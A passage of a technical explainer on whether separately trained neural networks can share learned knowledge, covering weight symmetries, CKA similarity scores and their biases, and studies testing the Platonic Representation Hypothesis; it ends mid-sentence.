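# How transferable learned knowledge is between separately trained AI models

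## What it means to transfer knowledge between separately trained models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Two networks trained separately can end up with much the same abilities. Transferring knowledge between them means letting one, the receiving model, use what the other, the source model, has learned, without repeating all of that training. The receiving model might copy some of the source model's weights, use its internal states as input, or train on its answers. How well each method works depends largely on how the two models are related, because separately trained networks store similar knowledge in different places.

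### Weights, layers and representations

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of that layer's activations for the input.

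Such a list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, and the distance between two vectors reflects how related their inputs are. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" lies fairly near those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

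Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, for every word or word-piece in its text, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Attention mostly carries information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Directions in this space sometimes correspond to concepts: researchers have found one that makes a model refuse more requests when they push the stream along it, and fewer when they push the other way.

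Training from scratch starts with random weights. Pretraining, the long first stage on a large body of data, produces a base model, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model share most of their training history, while models trained from different random weights have no weights in common at any point, even if they were trained on the same data.

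### Identical copies and everyone else

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained why this history matters in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). A digital model can run on many machines at once. Thousands of identical copies can each train on a different dataset and then average their weight changes, so that every copy has what all of them learned. Hinton contrasts this with analog computers that exploit the quirks of their own hardware. What such a machine has learned is useless to any other machine in its raw form, so a younger machine has to learn by mimicking the older one's outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". According to the abstract of Hinton's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

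Separately trained digital models fall between the two sides of this contrast. Their weights are stored in ordinary files that anyone with access can copy. But the five-thousandth weight in one model has no particular relation to the five-thousandth in another, so averaging them isn't obviously meaningful. In this respect, two rival companies' models are more like two of Hinton's analog machines than two copies of the same model.

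Whether separately trained models can share knowledge faster than by teaching each other through outputs is an empirical question. If internal transfer between unrelated models is easy, a skill or a bad habit that appears in one developer's system could soon appear in everyone else's. Otherwise, only copies of the same model will pool what they learn.

### Why the coordinates do not match

If two hidden neurons in a network with one hidden layer swap places, and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. The list of weights changes, and so does every hidden representation, because two of its coordinates have switched. More generally, if the network computes W₂σ(W₁x), then for any reordering P of the hidden neurons, the weights W₂P⁻¹ and PW₁ compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues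 such function-preserving symmetries. A layer of 4,096 neurons, which is an ordinary size, has 4,096! orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits.

Reordering neurons is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. Another is to double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. In an attention head, one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries (which encode what information is relevant to a position) as long as one applies the compensating change to the keys (which encode what information other positions have).

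A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this for transformers with a common type of normalisation, and showed how to convert others to that type. Their method rotates the vectors that enter the stream and those that each block writes into it, then undoes the rotation wherever a block or the final output layer reads from it. The team used this to shrink large models, rotating them so that the least important directions lined up with particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, then deleting those rows and columns. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance on their tests.

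A two-dimensional example shows how this affects transfer. Suppose the source model's first coordinate tracks how formal a text is and its second tracks whether the text is in French, while the receiving model reverses them. Adding the vector (1, 0) makes the source model more formal but pushes the receiving model toward French. The vector is expressed in the source model's coordinates, and until someone works out how those correspond to the receiving model's, a copied vector or weight is close to noise.

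Nothing in the usual training algorithms favors a standard ordering of neurons. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that these algorithms treat all neurons alike, so if the neurons are shuffled before training, the same training produces the same network with its neurons in the shuffled order.

Rotations are slightly different. In theory, the axes of the residual stream should have no special status, but in real transformers they have some. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A model's axes may therefore mean something within that model, but this is no reason to expect axis 12 to mean the same thing in another model.

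### An early test: convergent learning

If separately trained networks differed only by such symmetries, transfer would require only matching the parts of one network to those of another. A perfect match would exist, though it might be hard to compute. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether such a match exists in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, each from a different random start. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For every neuron in one network, the team then looked for the neuron in another whose responses to the validation images correlated best with its own.

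Many neurons had a near-perfect counterpart, but 17% of those in the first layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A neuron with no single match in another network may still encode something that network has learned, since one network might spread over several neurons what another puts in one. So the researchers also trained small linear maps to predict each neuron's activation from a few neurons in the other network. On average, 4.7 neurons were enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. The paper concludes that networks learn common subspaces but different axes within them, along with some features that only one network learns.

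The evidence for this is much better in the early layers. For the third to fifth layers, the maps predicted poorly even when they could use every neuron, and the team did not fully understand why. The experiment therefore does not show whether those layers had learned different things. This was also the easy case, because the networks differed only in their random initialization.

### Degrees of separation

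"Another model" can mean anything from a second copy to a system that has never seen a word of text.

| Pair of models | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | All weights | Only the inputs each receives |
| Fine-tuned models with a shared base model | Architecture and starting weights | Later training |
| Same architecture and data, another random start | Design and data | Initial weights, often the order of the data |
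| Same architecture, other data | Design | Initial weights (usually) and data |
| Another developer's architecture | Perhaps much of the same public text | Size, layout, often the way of cutting text into pieces |
| Another modality, such as images against text | At most the world that the data describe | The kind of input itself |

Product names are a poor guide to whether two models are related, because related models can come from different companies or differ in size. Zhu and colleagues built statistical tests that compare weights to tell whether two models began from independent random starts. On 21 models of the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (word-pieces). They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2. A variant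 of the test traced layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models to the larger Llama 3.1-8B. The tests work because fine-tuning mostly keeps neurons in the same positions, which also makes related models much easier to combine.

Changing only the random seed changes what a language model outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how much models trained from different seeds disagree about the next token. The models grew sharply more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again, though the smaller ones never completed this last step. They agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". Broader measures seem to vary less between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, across models with 14 to 410 million parameters, and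 reports highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outlier runs.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested several of these degrees. The experiment made a teacher model more likely to name a particular animal, used it to generate sequences of numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. A student passed if it then named the animal with higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the two models had the same random starting weights but were trained on the data in a different order, 47% passed, with a median gain of 6.0 points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

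In a second family, OLMo, the drop from the same model to any other was also large (from 9.6 points to between 2.1 and 3.4), but a shared start gave no visible advantage over a different one. The steps in the table above are therefore uneven, and only the first clearly produced a large drop in both families.

### Four different claims

People who say that knowledge "transfers" between models may have any of four claims in mind.

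- The models are similar. Given the same inputs, their representations have much the same arrangement, by some score.
- Their internal states are translatable. Some map turns the source model's vectors into vectors that the receiving model can use.
- Their weights are combinable. One can average them, or add part of one set to the other, and get a network that works.
- One model can teach the other. The receiving model acquires an ability or a trait by training on the source model's outputs.

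Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed analytically that simple linear networks can behave alike without being alike inside, and vice versa. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the result to networks with nonlinear neurons.

Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves a network's output unchanged but gives its representation a new coordinate. Duplicating the neuron and scaling it up can make that coordinate dominate the representation's geometry. Researchers used this method to build networks that compute exactly the same function although their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated, as well as networks with highly correlated tables that compute different functions.

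These examples are constructed, and ordinary training does not add oversized dead neurons. Both papers also identify pressures that tie geometry to function. Theiss and colleagues identify a preference for small weights, and Braun and colleagues identify robustness to noise in the weights. Still, the constructions show that inferring similar geometry from similar function, or the reverse, requires further argument.

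*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that similar representations guarantee similar function. But it uses a much stricter definition of similarity than the usual scores do, based on reconstructing the entire input. Representations that are similar in this sense are also similar for any task computable from the input.

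A map can translate one model's representations into another's even when their similarity score is low, but the score doesn't supply that map, so somebody has to find it. Rotating a representation, scaling it uniformly or adding a constant vector to it leaves many scores unchanged, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Other invertible linear maps can change these scores. For example, two representations may differ by an invertible linear map that stretches some directions and squeezes others. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, such a map generally preserves neither angles nor distances, so the score drops, although inverting the map would recover every vector exactly.

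Combining weights has even stricter requirements. Two models of different widths have no one-to-one pairing of weights to average, even if a good translator connects their residual streams. Even for networks of the same shape, Li and colleagues noted that directly averaging parameters works badly, and wondered whether matching the neurons first would help.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, is the least demanding kind of transfer because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. It can work between models with quite different internals, but it does not make those internals interchangeable. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher because its training started from its own random weights. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, and that some checkpoints (snapshots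 saved during training) are good teachers but poor students. CKA gives the same number whichever model comes first, so it cannot by itself predict which will be the better teacher.

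## Similarity scores: what CKA studies found and what they can show

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the standard similarity score, compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs, so the networks' coordinates don't need to match.

### The formula and a worked example

To compute the score, researchers run n inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The two layers can have different widths. The researchers then centre the matrices, subtracting each column's mean from its entries, and compute

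CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a neuron in one network varies with a neuron in the other, and the numerator sums the squares of these entries. XᵀX and YᵀY contain the same measure for pairs of neurons within each network. Dividing by their norms keeps the score between 0 and 1.

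CKA can also be understood as a comparison of two tables of dot products. The n × n table XXᵀ shows how similarly the first network represents each pair of inputs, and YYᵀ does the same for the second network. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the results gives ‖YᵀX‖², so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating a representation doesn't change its dot products, so it doesn't change the score.

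Suppose the first network places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The columns already average zero, and ‖XᵀX‖ is √8, or about 2.83. Here are three things a second network might do with the same points:

| Second network's version | ‖YᵀX‖² | ‖YᵀY‖ | CKA | Can one recover the original points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45° and doubled in size | 32 | 11.3 | 1 | Yes |
| Second coordinate deleted | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | No |
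| First coordinate multiplied by ten | 404 | 200 | 0.71 | Yes |

After the deletion, the third and fourth inputs are both at zero, so no later layer can distinguish them. The stretch gets the same CKA score as the deletion even though it loses no information, so a low score does not necessarily mean that any knowledge is missing.

The stretch lowers the score so much because CKA gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proved that the score depends on the square of a direction's variance. Multiplying a coordinate by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, so the other coordinate then has almost no effect on the score.

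### How CKA became the standard

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* as a way to compare neural networks, and proposed a simple test for any such score. They trained ten small image classifiers with the same architecture and data (CIFAR-10) from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a sensible score, this should be the layer at the same depth.

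Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. The earlier methods mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the weighted combinations of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly. Variants of CCA found the right layer between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

Unlike CKA, CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map, so it would give the stretched points above a perfect 1. This property is attractive, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that it makes a score useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Some invertible linear map will then generally carry any representation exactly onto any other, so all pairs of networks get the same score.

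Even with plentiful inputs, CCA has a problem because it counts every direction equally, while networks from different random starts are similar mostly along the few directions in which their activations vary most. In the second-to-last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. CKA gives more weight to the directions with the most variation, which is misleading in the four-point example but is also why CKA could identify the right layers.

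CCA did pass the test on transformers that the team trained to translate English into German, as did all the other methods. Linear CKA found the right layer between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on where in the layer the team read the activations, and one version of CCA did slightly better overall.

The paper also reported that wider networks were more alike. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones, and both differed much more from untrained networks.

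This test depends only on which of several layers scores highest, so CKA could still pass if something inflated every score by a similar amount. Such inflation matters a great deal for the many later studies that rely on the size of the score itself.

### High scores from pure noise

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The two representations are unrelated, so the score ought to be near zero.

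On the diagonal of XXᵀ, each input meets itself, and the entry is a sum of d squares, which comes to about d. Off the diagonal, each entry is a sum of d products of either sign, with a typical size of only √d. The same goes for YYᵀ. When one multiplies the tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the n diagonal products add up to about nd². The squared norm of each table is about nd² + n²d. The score is therefore about

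nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, that comes to 0.8. Every input resembles itself in both networks, and when there are many more neurons than inputs, this match dominates the score.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, generalize the formula to two layers of different widths and show how the bias can mislead in practice. They compared image classifiers with brain scans of people who had looked at the same pictures. When they shuffled the scans so that each was paired with the wrong picture, the ordinary CKA score hardly changed.

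The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Then define

H(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term multiplies the two tables entry by entry, as before, but without the diagonal. The other two terms redo the centring to allow for the missing entries. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)), and it can fall slightly below zero.

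The correction works well on noise. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated unrelated random representations with 8,192 dimensions and 200 samples. Ordinary CKA gave 0.976, as the formula predicts, and debiased CKA gave 0.001. In the brain study, debiased scores for the shuffled scans dropped to zero, and only some of the scores for correctly ordered scans stayed positive.

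Debiased CKA still has some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be exactly unbiased, and they study a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator. For comparing language models, using debiased rather than ordinary CKA matters far more than removing the remaining bias, since a layer often has thousands of neurons and a study may use only a few hundred prompts.

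### Outliers and missing information

Even with more data, a few inputs far from the centre can dominate the whole table, because dot products grow with distance from the centre.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a trained network's representations of 10,000 images, then moved one class in the copy further from the rest, in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. The CKA score between the original and the copy fell quickly to about zero, though a single linear classifier could sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image's representation far enough also lowered the score sharply.

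Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while trying to keep its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.4%, whether they made all the layers look alike or all look different. They could also make the grid of layer-to-layer scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and they say that many applications may never meet the worst cases. But the experiment shows that CKA scores are only loosely tied to what a network computes.

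The opposite error also happens, and is arguably worse for questions about transfer. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the independent directions of variation, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They tested how many they could delete before CKA showed a bigger difference than it does between two BERT models with different random seeds.

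CKA did not register the change until 97%. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that read a sentence's sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that finds the best rotation of one representation onto the other, registered the change at about 85%, when accuracy was still 70%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) ran a similar test on image classifiers and found a CKA threshold of 99%.

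Two models can score as high on CKA as nearly identical models do, even when one model's layer lacks much of the information in the other's. This can happen because CKA gives very little weight to directions along which activations vary little, and those directions carry usable information.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used CKA to ask whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They studied 16 models from 8 families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. They took activations from the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

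The 14 models had a higher average CKA with random weights (0.864) than after training (0.612). Nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an input's closest neighbours that two models have in common, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less similar.

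They also found that agreement depends on depth. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The trained models' average CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. On this account, models process a problem in similar ways and then compute their answers differently.

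That would matter for transfer, since it suggests that two models are better connected at their early layers. But the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The layers after the decision score 0.274, yet elsewhere the paper gives an average CKA of 0.944 for the trained models' middle layers and 0.917 for their deep layers, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The dividing line is also debatable, because a classifier may be able to predict a model's success well before the model has settled on an answer.

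The models' representations were also more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. The gap was nearly the same after adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The pattern reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the difference was negligible for common sense. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make a model spread its attention thinly over the whole prompt, which reduces the differences between models, though their evidence for this is correlational.

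Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, and applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so little information carried over. Deleting the relevant directions from a model changed only 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a larger version of the test. The models may share some information that they hardly use, or the linear deletion could have missed other copies of it.

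### Does architecture explain the similarity?

Usama and Chang do not debias their CKA scores. They cite Murphy and colleagues but use the ordinary formula, and they rely on centring the activations and on neighbour overlap to address the bias. Centring is already part of CKA and does not remove the bias from the diagonal terms.

The bias could be large here. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, which is typical of a model with 7 billion parameters, pure noise would score about 0.84 on 800 problems and about 0.95 on the groups of roughly 200 hard or easy problems. The trained models scored 0.612, lower than noise would on 800 problems. This is possible because real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which shrinks the bias. The bias may therefore differ before and after training. If random weights spread the activations more evenly, the bias would raise the untrained models' scores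 more.

The untrained models do arrange the prompts in similar ways, and bias can't fully explain their similarity scores. Neighbour overlap avoids that bias because it never counts an input as its own neighbour. With five neighbours among 800 problems, unrelated models would overlap by less than 1%, but the untrained models overlapped by 59%.

That does not make architecture the cause, because all the models read the same prompts, and two prompts that share many words tend to produce similar activations even in a random network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this effect with image classifiers in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. At the first layer, two randomised networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its own fine-tuned version. After the team subtracted the part of each similarity table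 that the raw images could predict, the scores fell to 0.43 and 0.72, respectively. This comparison used only 20 images, so finite-sample bias probably inflated the original scores as well. In a larger test, the correction raised the share of trained pairs that stood out from random ones from 24% to 50%.

Tang, Wu and colleagues came closest to directly checking the language-model result. They computed debiased CKA on 200 questions for seven models from several developers, including some models that Usama and Chang also used. The trained models averaged 0.69, with every pair between 0.61 and 0.80. When the researchers kept the architectures but randomised the weights, the average fell to 0.46, which shows that training made these models more alike.

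Besides debiasing, the two studies differ in their models and questions, which overlap only partly. Rerunning the first study with debiased scores would show how much the correction matters. This should be easy because the code is public and the original experiments took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

Other comparisons also suggest that the scoring method can determine the result. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared two small language models from Alibaba and Google with quite different architectures. By CKA, the untrained versions were very similar (about 0.81) and the trained versions almost unrelated (about 0.01). Neighbour overlap instead rose with training, from at most 0.06 to at least 0.18. The paper attributes this to a few dimensions with enormous activations in the trained models,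 which is the outlier problem again. The study used only one pair of models and a small set of words, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. For image encoders, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models are 30 to 100 times more aligned than random ones.

Even if untrained models did agree more than trained ones, the trained models' agreement might not be left over from the start, because training could erase one shared arrangement and build another. Testing this requires comparing trained networks with untrained ones. Kornblith and colleagues did this for their image classifiers and found much less similarity than between two trained networks, so most of the agreement in that case came from training.

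Architecture and shared inputs probably account for some of the similarity between language models, since 0.46 is well above zero. The stronger claim, that training makes models less similar, looks doubtful. Subtracting 0.46 from 0.69 doesn't give the learned part of the similarity, because CKA is a cosine and its parts don't add up that way.

Even a debiased score is weak evidence of how two particular models are related. Tang, Wu and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. These pairs averaged 0.80, against 0.65 for pairs in which neither model descended from the other, but the two groups' scores overlapped. For example, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly lower with its instruction-tuned version (0.674) than with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), a separately trained model from the same company.

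## Do models grow more alike as they improve?

If better models are more similar, transferring knowledge between them should become easier as AI improves. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are the shadows, and larger models trained on more varied data recover more of the world that produces them.

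### The main experiment

If the hypothesis is right, a model trained only on images and one trained only on text should become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families.

To compare two models, they used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model, and counted how many of these belonged to the same ten images. With n items and k neighbours, the score is

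overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in model A. If the two models are unrelated, each neighbour in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). Here that is about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. The highest score was 0.16, which is sixteen times chance, but the two models still shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

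"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Many were small networks trained on synthetic images, so the weak models differed from the strong ones in training data as well as ability.

The team chose overlap after first trying centered kernel alignment (CKA), which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. That is reasonable, but it means the main evidence for the hypothesis comes from a looser measure that they adopted after a stricter one had shown little.

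### Shuffling the captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more similar. One is width, which inflates CKA when there are few inputs. The widest language models in this experiment had eight times as many dimensions as there were captions. Width doesn't affect the chance level of neighbour overlap, which is k/(n − 1).

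The other is depth. Huh and colleagues did not know which layers to compare, so they scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score. With M pairs of layers, the best score between unrelated models can exceed the average by an amount that can grow as fast as √(log M). Deeper models have more pairs, which gives them an advantage.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Shuffling leaves each model's vectors as they were and destroys only the relation between them. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded, and defined the corrected score as

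(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models' neighbours seemed to match but the distances to them did not. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

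This is a weaker version of the original claim, since two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. It's also uncertain whether the CKA trend has disappeared, because with only twelve language models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with either no trend or a fairly strong one.

### Fifteen million images

In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles, so two models can agree because the collection contains no closer matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 images as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. There, a vision model may pick another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

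With k = 10, overlap between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Using longer captions, trying other models and searching again for the best layers at each dataset size did not prevent the drop.

The chance level also falls as the collection grows, and an overlap of 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that two models with the same representation would share their neighbours in a collection of any size, so beating chance isn't the relevant test. Their controls support this, since pairs of models of the same modality kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. These pairs included DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision models with different training methods.

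When the team set k to 1% of the items, whatever the size of the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement on broad categories. Similarly, at a million items, the link with language-model quality disappeared for k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the items.

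Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend had continued. They fitted a line relating benchmark scores to alignment with DINOv2 for the 19 language models in the original study, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer ones. For benchmarks of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment. For two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, it still had some predictive value. Alignment had stopped rising while the models' reasoning scores kept improving.

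That plateau may come from the test rather than the language models. The test used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short, and Koepke and colleagues themselves argue that short captions limit how much alignment anyone can measure. A stronger language model cannot recover details of a picture that its caption leaves out. The vision models were also held fixed, which may have limited alignment too, although all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result.

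To see whether richer text would close the gap, the team had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. They measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances between inputs. Agreement between images and text rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51–58% of the level that vision models reach with each other, or 83–92% when measured by CKA.

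CKA comes out higher because it emphasizes the directions in which activations vary most. RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the top three directions in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all of them. Models of the same modality agree on the remaining directions, so those directions aren't noise.

The two modalities evidently share some detail as well as categories. Among pictures of the same class, agreement between images and text reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, a higher share than for the overall ordering. This result fits less well with the idea that the models share categories but differ in details.

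### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the Aristotelian argument. Neighbour overlap differs from CKA both in being local rather than global and in depending only on which items are close, not on numerical similarities. If one measure keeps its trend and the other loses it, either difference could be the reason.

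They therefore looked for a global score that doesn't use the size of distances, and chose one based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, |T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1). On the same 204 pairs of models, with Gröger and colleagues' correction, this score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

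The team then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. At this setting, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. With τ = 0.01 each kept about 6%, and the rise with model size became flatter as the requirement grew stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on structure, both local and global, much more than on distances.

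The part about distances agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found. The claim about global structure is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree partly reflects local structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use the fact that every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left out one of these links, adding it would create a loop containing another, longer link from the same item. Removing that longer link would give a tree with a shorter total length, so the original tree wasn't minimal.

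At least half of the links in any minimum spanning tree therefore join a point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues examined 136 pairs of vision and language models and found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the two models' trees. Tree overlap is thus mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which explains the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models. The earlier comparison did mix two things, as You and colleagues said, but their tree does not show that global structure converges.

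### How a correction can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned whether the CKA trend had really vanished. They start from the exact average of CKA over all shuffles,

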